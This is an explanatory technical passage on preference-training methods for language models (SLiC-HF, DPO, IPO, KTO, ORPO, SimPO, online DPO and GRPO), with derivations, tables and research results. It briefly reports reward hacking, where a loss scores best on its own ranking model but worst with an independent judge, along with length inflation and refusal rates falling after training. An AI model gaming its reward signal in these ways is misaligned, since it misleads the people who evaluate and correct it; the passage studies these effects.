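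They set δ to 1. Suppose the preferred summary has a log-likelihood of −42 and the other has −40, so the worse summary is about 7.4 times as likely. The first term is then

max(0, 1 + 42 − 40) = 3

If training moves the two values to −40.5 and −41, the preferred summary leads by 0.5 and the term falls to 0.5. At −40.2 and −41.4, the lead is 1.2, which exceeds the margin, so the term is zero. This is called a hinge loss. *3D-Properties* (2024) shows from the loss's derivatives that once a pair meets the margin, only the regulariser still acts on it.

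If the first term reached zero for every training pair, the model's ranking accuracy on those pairs would be 100%. Even the ideal RLHF policy could rank some pairs incorrectly, because its likelihoods still depend partly on the reference model.

### Direct training and sample-and-rank

The simplest version, SLiC-HF-direct, trains directly on the human comparisons. It needs no reward model or sampling and is almost as easy to set up as fine-tuning. Its weakness is that the summaries people compared may be unlike those the model would write.

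The other version, sample-and-rank, trains a model on the human comparisons and then uses it to rank the SFT model's own summaries. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of ranking model, each with 11 billion parameters. The pointwise reward model scores a single summary by the probability of the label "Good", while the pairwise ranking model picks the better of two summaries. On held-out comparisons, the pairwise model matched the human choice 73.2% of the time and the pointwise model 71.3%. The team suggests that converting pairwise judgements into scores for single summaries adds noise.

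For each post, the SFT model generates eight summaries, and the ranking model compares them in a knockout tournament. Four first-round comparisons leave four summaries, two more leave two, and a final comparison determines the best. This takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and each one becomes a preference pair for training. The overall winner is the preferred summary in three of the seven pairs, so the best summaries have extra influence on training.

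That extra influence may not help much. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared a full tournament with its first round alone, using DPO's loss. The full tournament raised the win rate from 88.6% to 90.7% as judged by the ranking model, but the two win rates were 68.5% and 68.6% as judged by PaLM-2 Large, which had played no part in the training.

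Training with either version of SLiC-HF takes much less compute and memory than PPO, because it updates only one network and does no sampling. Sample-and-rank needs roughly as many sampled summaries as OpenAI's PPO run, but they all come from the same frozen model, so developers can generate and rank them in parallel before training.

### Results on TL;DR

Zhao and colleagues compared both versions with further fine-tuning of their 770-million-parameter TL;DR model, using the ranking model as the judge:

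| Training | Average words | Win rate against references |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 45% |
| More SFT, on the summaries people preferred | 31.2 | 52% |
| More SFT, on the best of eight samples (ranking model) | 28.3 | 65% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 83% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank (reward model) | 38.4 | 82% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank (ranking model) | 38.0 | 86% |

Training the model to imitate good summaries helped much less than training it on the contrast between better and worse ones. Using an 11-billion-parameter policy raised the win rate from 86% to 96%, but sampling 64 candidates instead of eight made almost no difference.

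The ranking model also selected the training pairs for the version that scored highest, so its scores are not an independent test. The team therefore asked crowd workers to compare four summaries of each of 100 posts. The workers chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the SFT and further fine-tuned models 5% each.

The team also compared SLiC-HF with the RLHF summarizer from Stiennon and colleagues, which had more than 6 billion parameters. Raters preferred SLiC-HF by 66% to 34% when the ranking model chose its training pairs. When the reward model chose them, the split was 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. The two teams' SFT models had also split 56% to 44%, so this second result is little evidence that SLiC-HF is better than PPO.

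The first result also does not isolate the effect of the training method. Zhao and colleagues used summaries that OpenAI had released instead of running PPO themselves. The two systems differed in architecture, and SLiC-HF had a larger judge. The result is still notable because the SLiC-HF model could match or beat one about eight times its size.

### Longer summaries

SLiC-HF's summaries were also longer than the competing ones. In the comparison SLiC-HF won against the RLHF model, its summaries averaged 37 words and the RLHF model's averaged 33. To control for this, the team grouped summaries by length relative to the reference and compared quality ratings within each group. SLiC-HF was still rated clearly above SFT, but about the same as the RLHF model. Its 66% win rate is therefore probably due in part to length.

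In the direct version, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. The 83% in the table comes from a checkpoint saved before they grew too long, which the team picked using the ranking model. The sample-and-rank version converged reliably. The team suspects the direct version was less stable because it trained on other models' summaries, which differ from its own.

The loss may itself encourage longer summaries, because it uses raw likelihood, which tends to be lower for longer texts. In the earlier example, a 48-token summary had a log-likelihood 5.4 lower than a 24-token one. When people prefer the longer summary, the hinge loss is 6.4. When they prefer the shorter one, its log-likelihood is already higher by more than the margin, so the loss is zero. Early in training, the pairs in which people preferred the longer summary would therefore have most of the influence.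 This could explain why both versions lengthened summaries, though not why only the direct one failed to settle.

*SimPO* (2024) reported similar evidence from experiments with a variant of DPO that uses length-normalised likelihood. Without the normalisation, the trained model wrote long, repetitive text. When the preferred response was shorter, the model also tended to give it a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. Training on raw likelihood can therefore leave the two responses in the wrong order when their likelihoods are normalised by length.

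### Reusing old comparisons

SLiC-HF needed no new human labels for training. It reused about 64,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected to train OpenAI's models. Most of the summaries being compared came from those models, so this was off-policy data, meaning outputs from a model other than the one being trained. Reusing such data could save a developer from paying for new comparisons each time the model changes.

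How well SLiC-HF works depends on how the developer uses the human comparisons. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on conversations between people and an AI assistant. PaLM-2 Large compared the trained model's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset. SLiC-HF's win rate was 16% with direct training and 31% with sample-and-rank. With DPO's loss, the rates were 24% and 40%. The human comparisons were the same in each case, so the gain came from training a judge on them and applying it to the model's own outputs.

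The ranking model still has to be accurate on the new model's summaries. Zhao and colleagues reported 73.2% accuracy on summaries from the older models, but did not report its accuracy on the new ones. The human evaluations suggest it was accurate enough for this task. A developer who moves to a new task or a much stronger model might still need fresh comparisons.

### Output quality and the ranking of outputs

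SLiC-HF trains a model to give the preferred of two summaries a higher likelihood, but Zhao and colleagues measured only the quality of the summaries the model wrote. They did not report its ranking accuracy on held-out human comparisons or test whether a good summary of one post had a higher likelihood than a bad summary of another.

The loss gives little reason to expect that it would, because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt and training never compares likelihoods across prompts. Suppose the good and bad summaries of one post have log-likelihoods of −20 and −22, and those of a second post have −50 and −52. Both pairs meet the margin of 1, yet the bad summary of the first post is far more likely than the good summary of the second. A measure such as Calibration-AUC would count that as an error.

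### SLiC after 2023

Later researchers mostly treated SLiC as a variation on DPO. Liu and colleagues, who included most of the SLiC-HF team, pointed out that SLiC's hinge loss comes from support vector machines and DPO's loss from logistic regression, two standard ways to train a classifier. They changed SLiC's loss to divide each likelihood by the SFT model's, as DPO does, and dropped the regulariser after finding that it made no clear difference.

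On TL;DR, the original hinge loss did best according to the ranking model and worst according to PaLM-2 Large:

| Loss, with sample-and-rank | Win rate, ranking model | Win rate, PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Original hinge | 90.2% | 67.3% |
| Hinge, divided by SFT likelihood | 88.0% | 68.5% |
| DPO | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Liu and colleagues regard this as reward hacking. The differences here are small, but with direct training, the original hinge loss had a win rate of 61% and DPO had 68%, as judged by PaLM-2 Large.

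The name "SLiC" soon came to refer to the revised loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) calls it "the SLiC loss", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the "hinge" setting for DPO training in TRL, a widely used software library. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) group it with DPO in one family of losses and find that these losses perform about equally well on summarization once β is tuned.

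The revision removes SLiC's distinctive feature. The loss now depends on how much each output's likelihood has changed from its value under the SFT model, so it can reach zero while the worse output is still more likely.

The original SLiC-HF is now used mainly as a baseline, and usually a weak one. The SimPO experiments used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. SLiC-HF's length-corrected win rate was 3 to 13 percentage points lower than DPO's in all four setups.

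The hinge loss may not be the cause of SLiC-HF's weaker results. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined it with length-normalised likelihood and dropped the regulariser. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this method had a length-corrected win rate of 46.7%, compared with 40.2% for DPO and 26.9% for SLiC-HF. Later in the run, 48% to 58% of the training pairs had met the margin and no longer affected the model. Wu and colleagues think this helped prevent overfitting.

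SLiC-HF still appears in comparisons. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) lists scores of 33.9% for SLiC-HF and 48.2% for DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but takes both figures from the SimPO paper.

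## Direct preference optimisation and its variants

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or sampling text during training. The direct version of SLiC-HF does the same, but DPO's loss is derived from the RLHF objective, and its ideal solution is the policy that RLHF aims for. DPO trains the change in an answer's likelihood relative to the reference model, rather than the likelihood itself, to follow human preferences.

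### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts with the formula for π*, the best policy under the RLHF objective, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and divides by Z(x). Nobody can compute this policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes as intractable. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different outputs of ten tokens.

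In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem by using the formula in reverse. They start from a policy and ask which reward would make it the best one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

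P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(β log[π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Everything on the right is now the likelihood of a known text, which a model can supply in one pass. The last step is to replace π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and adjust its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible:

DPO loss = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])]

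The DPO loss is the one RLHF uses to fit a reward model, with the implicit reward, β log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], in place of the reward. Fitting the implicit reward also trains the policy, so DPO needs two networks instead of the four PPO needs. The same derivation works when raters rank more than two answers.

### What an update does

The gradient of the loss shows how training changes the model:

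gradient = −β E[w · (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))]

w = σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w)

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The weight w is the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal, 0.95 when the worse answer leads by 3, and 0.05 when the better answer leads by 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weight, the model could degenerate into producing poor text.

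Consider again the two summaries from the SLiC-HF example, where the SFT model gives the preferred one a log-likelihood of −42 and the other −40. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, so both implicit rewards start at zero. Suppose an update moves the log-likelihoods to −41 and −40.5, with β = 0.1:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, preferred summary | −42 | −41 |
| Log-likelihood, other summary | −40 | −40.5 |
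| Implicit reward, preferred summary | 0 | 0.10 |
| Implicit reward, other summary | 0 | −0.05 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Weight w | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The implicit reward is now higher for the better summary, but the worse one is still 1.6 times as likely. Further training would probably make the better summary more likely than the worse one, since the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows and reaches 0.05 only when that gap is about 30. But the loss depends only on this gap, so it can also fall while both summaries become less likely.

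### What the implicit reward measures

The paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and its main theorem makes this precise. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, because they then predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. The theorem is that every reward function is equivalent to one of the form β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. DPO can therefore represent any reward that a separate reward model could learn from comparisons.

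The theorem does not make implicit rewards comparable between prompts. In the earlier RLHF example, the answers to one prompt had rewards of 1 and 0, and the answers to the other had rewards of −4 and −5. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy's implicit rewards are 0.59 and −0.41 for both prompts, so the five-point difference between the prompts is lost.

The theorem also concerns a ratio between two models, so ranking answers by implicit reward requires the reference model as well as the trained one. The trained model's likelihood alone can give a different order. Meng, Xia and Chen tested this in *SimPO* on the training pairs. Among the pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half had the opposite order by average log-probability per token.

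### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, so the team knew the true reward and could compare how much each method gained at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier itself.

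The second task was TL;DR summarization, using human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written references. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's was 57%. At higher temperatures, PPO's summaries became much worse, while DPO's declined less. Further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries barely improved on SFT. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the references and PPO won 26%.

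People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when prompted to pick a concise summary, but 47% when prompted only to pick the better one. The choice of prompt could therefore reverse GPT-4's result.

The evidence on the third task, replying to a user's message, is weaker. The team trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, but could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat even the base version of Pythia 2.8B. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or exceeded its performance. The experiments showed that DPO could compete with the PPO systems available to the team, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that later analyses found that it performed worse than online methods such as PPO.

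### IPO: a target for the gap

Many researchers have since modified DPO. A survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, describes eight variants that train on a fixed dataset.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) removes the assumption that each answer has a hidden reward that explains people's choices. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO still relies on this assumption. The assumption can fail, for example if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

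The assumption also causes problems when people agree. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the preferred answer appears to win 100% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that implies an infinite difference in reward, and DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. A separate reward model would normally keep the gap finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* explains that without one, DPO can drift towards a policy that always gives the same answer.

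IPO instead maximises the probability that the policy's answer beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus a KL penalty of strength τ. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the ideal policy can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). The resulting loss for a pair is

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the other. With τ = 0.1, the target for h is 5. In the example above, h rises from 0 to 1.5, so the loss falls from 25 to 12.25. If h went past 5, the loss would start to rise again.

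A fixed target can also be too small to correct the SFT model's ranking. The SFT model gave the preferred summary a log-likelihood 2 lower than the other's, so a target of 5 would put it 3 ahead. With τ = 0.5 the target is only 1, and the loss would reach zero while the preferred summary was still 1 behind. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows that IPO ranks every pair correctly by likelihood only if the target exceeds the largest log-likelihood margin by which the reference model favours the wrong response.

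### KTO: single labels

Preference pairs are relatively scarce and expensive. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace them with single outputs marked as good or bad, which they describe as cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With r as the log-ratio log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], the losses are

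good output: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

bad output: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers compensate for having more labels of one kind. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. To save compute, KTO pairs prompts with outputs written for other prompts in the same batch and averages their log-ratios, replacing a negative average with zero. If training made all outputs of a certain kind more likely, z₀ would rise too and the loss would not improve, so the model has to learn what makes the good outputs good.

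Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad output for KTO. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO matched or outperformed DPO at every size. In a separate test, replacing DPO with KTO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%.

KTO also worked with unbalanced data. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still beat DPO after the team discarded up to 90% of the good outputs. With only one output per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, a Mistral model trained with KTO had a win rate of 63%, against 60% for DPO on the full set of pairs. The margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude that KTO matched DPO with much less data.

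*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* suggests that KTO benefits from ignoring some examples. Its loss flattens at both ends, so an output marked "good" has little influence on training if the model's implied reward for it is very low. This helps if the label is wrong, but it can prevent the model from learning difficult cases.

### ORPO and SimPO: no reference model

Both of these methods drop the reference model and train on length-normalised likelihood. ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, also merges preference training with SFT. With p(y) as the geometric mean of an output's token probabilities, *RainbowPO* (2024) gives its loss as

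ORPO loss = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log[p(y_w) / (1 − p(y_w))] − log[p(y_l) / (1 − p(y_l))])

The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, and the second compares the odds of the two answers. *ORPO* (2024) argues that a ratio of probabilities would suppress rejected answers too strongly while the model is still learning the task. For example, if p(y_w) is 0.8, the input of σ reaches 2 when p(y_l) falls to 0.11 with a probability ratio, but to only 0.35 with an odds ratio.

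SimPO, for simple preference optimisation, keeps SFT as a separate stage. Its loss has the same form as DPO's but uses a different score:

SimPO loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in y, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. The score is β times the average log-probability per token, which is close to what a model maximises when it generates text. Lowering the loss should therefore lead the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability than the rejected one, which lowering DPO's loss does not guarantee.

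In the *SimPO* experiments, dropping the reference model cut running time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10%. For a 70-billion-parameter model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that this saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory, but warns that a model trained without a reference can drift or collapse more easily. DPO could save the same memory by computing the reference likelihoods before training, though most implementations do not.

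Meng and colleagues compared the methods in four setups, tuning each method separately. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
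| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

Only SimPO beat DPO, and its own developers ran the test. KTO's lower scores conflict with the results of Ethayarajh and colleagues, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend on the data and the benchmark. Some evidence from real users favours SimPO, which moved Google's Gemma 2 9B from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes.

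A model's accuracy at ranking existing answers can be a misleading measure of how well it writes its own. As Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's margin, γ, the model's score ranked held-out pairs more accurately, but the model's win rate rose and then fell.

### Iterative DPO

Standard DPO is an offline method, so it trains on a fixed set of answers. As the model changes, these answers become less like the ones it would write. Iterative DPO samples new answers from the latest model, labels them, trains on the new pairs and repeats. Developers usually label each round with a reward model or an AI judge instead of people, which brings back a component that DPO had removed.

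| Method | Labels | Models in memory during training | Score being trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Policy, reference | β × log-ratio of policy to reference |
| IPO | Preference pairs | Policy, reference | Log-ratio, with a fixed target for the gap |
| KTO | Single outputs, good or bad | Policy, reference | Log-ratio compared with z₀ |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | Policy | Log-odds of the length-normalised likelihood |
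| SimPO | Preference pairs | Policy | β × average log-probability per token |
| Iterative DPO | Pairs of fresh samples | Policy, reference, plus any reward model while labelling | β × log-ratio of policy to reference |

### Comparisons with online reinforcement learning

Recent comparisons mostly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as the online method. GRPO is a simplified form of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value network.

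Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO and with DPO, varying how often they updated the model that generated DPO's samples. Offline DPO took all its samples from the starting model. The semi-online version in the table updated the sampling model every 10 training steps, and online DPO updated it at every step. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers. For chat, DPO trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

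| Training | MATH500, accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Training on fresh samples mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Offline DPO was clearly behind on all three tests, even though its training answers came from the model it started from. Online DPO and GRPO were about equal on mathematics, and each did better on one of the two chat tests. Semi-online DPO came close to online DPO on two of the tests, and it is more practical because many machines can generate answers in parallel between updates.

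Online DPO training often diverged suddenly until the team adjusted the optimiser. On chat tasks, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The experiments cover only one starting model.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found a somewhat clearer overall advantage for GRPO. They compared it with PPO and a form of DPO that draws pairs from the current policy, using a reward model with all three to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 7,500 real user requests. *HARGO* (2026) reports that DPO and SimPO underperformed on tasks in a much narrower field, high-performance computing, and notes that both depend on the quality of the preference data.

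By 2025, developers widely used both DPO and GRPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues call the "gold standard" methods for this stage of training. They say DPO is popular for open-ended tasks because its offline training is simple, and GRPO is popular because of its success with reasoning models such as the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that DPO is more stable than PPO but may explore fewer kinds of answer. Bhaskar and colleagues report that Meta's recipe for Llama 3.1 Instruct included several rounds of preference optimisation in addition to SFT.

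Developers also need to decide which rewards to combine. When Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO on chat prompts alone, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3% and gave a higher Arena-Hard score (57.1) than training on chat prompts alone.

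## Whether preference-trained models give better answers higher likelihood

In 2024, researchers tested early open models trained with RLHF and DPO on pairs of answers that people had already compared. Most of the models gave the better answer higher likelihood in fewer than 60% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Other training objectives can bring this ranking accuracy close to 100%, but in experiments from 2026, the models with the highest accuracy tended to write the worst answers.

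### The 2024 measurements

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested the common belief that preference training teaches a model to give preferred answers higher likelihood. They drew 1,000 examples from each of several public preference datasets and computed the likelihood that models including Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, Google's Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO gave to each answer. Most models gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood in fewer than 60% of examples.

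The team also worked out how well a model could rank if training optimised the RLHF or DPO objective perfectly. With α as the share of raters who preferred y_w, the ideal policy satisfies

π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

This is the best RLHF policy from before, with the raters' votes in place of the rewards. The pair is in the right order when the ratio exceeds 1. The team computed both actual and ideal accuracy on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with rated answers. The ideal depends on β, so the table gives the median over a range of values:

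| Model | Length-normalised: actual | Ideal | Raw likelihood: actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

Length explains much of the difference between the two actual scores. People usually preferred the longer answer, and a longer answer tends to have a lower raw likelihood, so raw likelihood scored below chance. Normalising by length brought the models only slightly above chance.

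The ideal figures are probably too high. When every rater chose the same answer, the team set α just below 1, which makes the ideal policy almost certain to rank the pair correctly. A handful of unanimous votes doesn't justify that much certainty. But even if the ideal figures were much lower, the models would still fall well short of them. All four models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the scores don't describe current systems.

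### Why DPO rarely reverses a wrong order

The reference models ranked just as badly, so preference training had many wrong rankings to correct. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between assistant replies, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell steadily, mostly because the model widened the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B gave similar results, though all the experiments used the same dataset.

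A short theorem explains this. For one pair, let c be the amount by which the reference model favours the worse answer, and g the amount by which the model in training favours the better one:

c = log π_ref(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)

g = log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)

Both are in nats, the units of natural logarithms. DPO's loss for the pair is then

loss = −log σ(β(g + c))

The order is right when g is at least zero. Because the loss falls as g rises, this happens exactly when the loss is no higher than −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, since g begins at −c. With β = 0.1, correcting the order requires the following:

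| c, in nats | Loss at which the order becomes right | Preference probability the model must imply | DPO's weight on the pair at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 55% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The first row is the pair of summaries from the earlier DPO example. Log-likelihoods add up over tokens, so two answers of 200 tokens each reach a c of 50 with an average difference of only 0.25 nats per token. The pairs that Chen and colleagues identified as hardest to correct were indeed much longer than the easy ones.

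The last column shows why training stalls. DPO gives a pair less weight as the implicit reward increasingly favours the better answer, even if the worse answer still has the higher likelihood. With c = 50, the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.007 before the order changes. Disagreement among raters also limits how large a c training can overcome. If 80% of raters prefer the better answer, a model that fits their preferences exactly implies a probability of 80%, which corrects the order only when c is below 14.

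Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) reach a similar diagnosis in *AMaPO* by comparing the gradients of several methods. DPO's gradient can be too small on pairs the model ranks wrongly, while SimPO's fixed margin can keep updating the model on pairs it already ranks correctly. Their method sets a separate margin for each pair, which is zero if the model ranks the pair correctly and higher if it doesn't. They report higher ranking accuracy than existing methods and better results on instruction-following and reasoning tests.

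### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose training moves the better summary's log-likelihood from −42 to −50 and the worse one's from −40 to −60. The better summary is now more likely than the worse one, and the loss has fallen to 0.26, but the better summary is about 3,000 times less likely than it was before training.

Preference training can reduce the loss while lowering the average log-probability of the preferred answers, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected answers also dropped sharply on test data.

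The lost probability must go to other answers. If those answers are as good as the preferred one, the displacement is harmless. To see how harmful it could be, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability moved to "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

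This happens because a model chooses its next token by comparing its latest hidden state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Training on the pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The two words have similar meanings and similar vectors, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

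Longer answers behave in much the same way. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With S_w and S_l as the sums of the model's hidden states over the preferred and the other answer, it is

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

They sorted two preference datasets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-rated answers, higher-scoring groups always showed more displacement, and in the lowest-scoring group the preferred answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

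Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two replies to each unsafe prompt in a set, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies had been refusals, so the training mostly contrasted one refusal with another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

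*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a more general condition. A DPO step raises an answer's likelihood if the answer wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts, and lowers the likelihood if the answer wins fewer. A good answer can therefore lose probability because the model overestimates how often people prefer it.

Ranking accuracy cannot detect this because it compares only the two answers in a pair. A model may correctly rank one refusal above another while giving a harmful reply more probability than either. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, since DPO has improved many models there.

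### Likelihood over-optimisation

One response to displacement is to keep the preferred answers likely. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this makes a model better. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and the 35-billion-parameter Cohere Command R with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC-HF, using six settings for each method. During training, they recorded the likelihood of held-out answers and used a reward model to compare the trained model's replies to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

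Replies were best when the likelihood of the preferred answers and the likelihood gap between preferred and rejected answers were both moderate. Increasing either one did not reliably improve the replies. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. DPO and IPO runs with very large gaps often got worse after about 1,000 steps.

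Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a slightly lower likelihood for the preferred answers to more varied output, with the model less tied to the wording of its training answers and able to handle new prompts better. However, models that gave the preferred answers higher likelihood were better at factual recall, as measured by two sets of trivia questions. Adding an SFT term had little effect on the replies unless it changed the likelihoods, and when it did, it could push them too high.

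The entropy and total probability of the ten most likely next tokens can indicate that likelihood has fallen too far. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability among those tokens. With DPO and IPO, it rose and then fell, often turning at about the same time as the win probability. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' total probability shrank, so the model more often picked an unlikely token.

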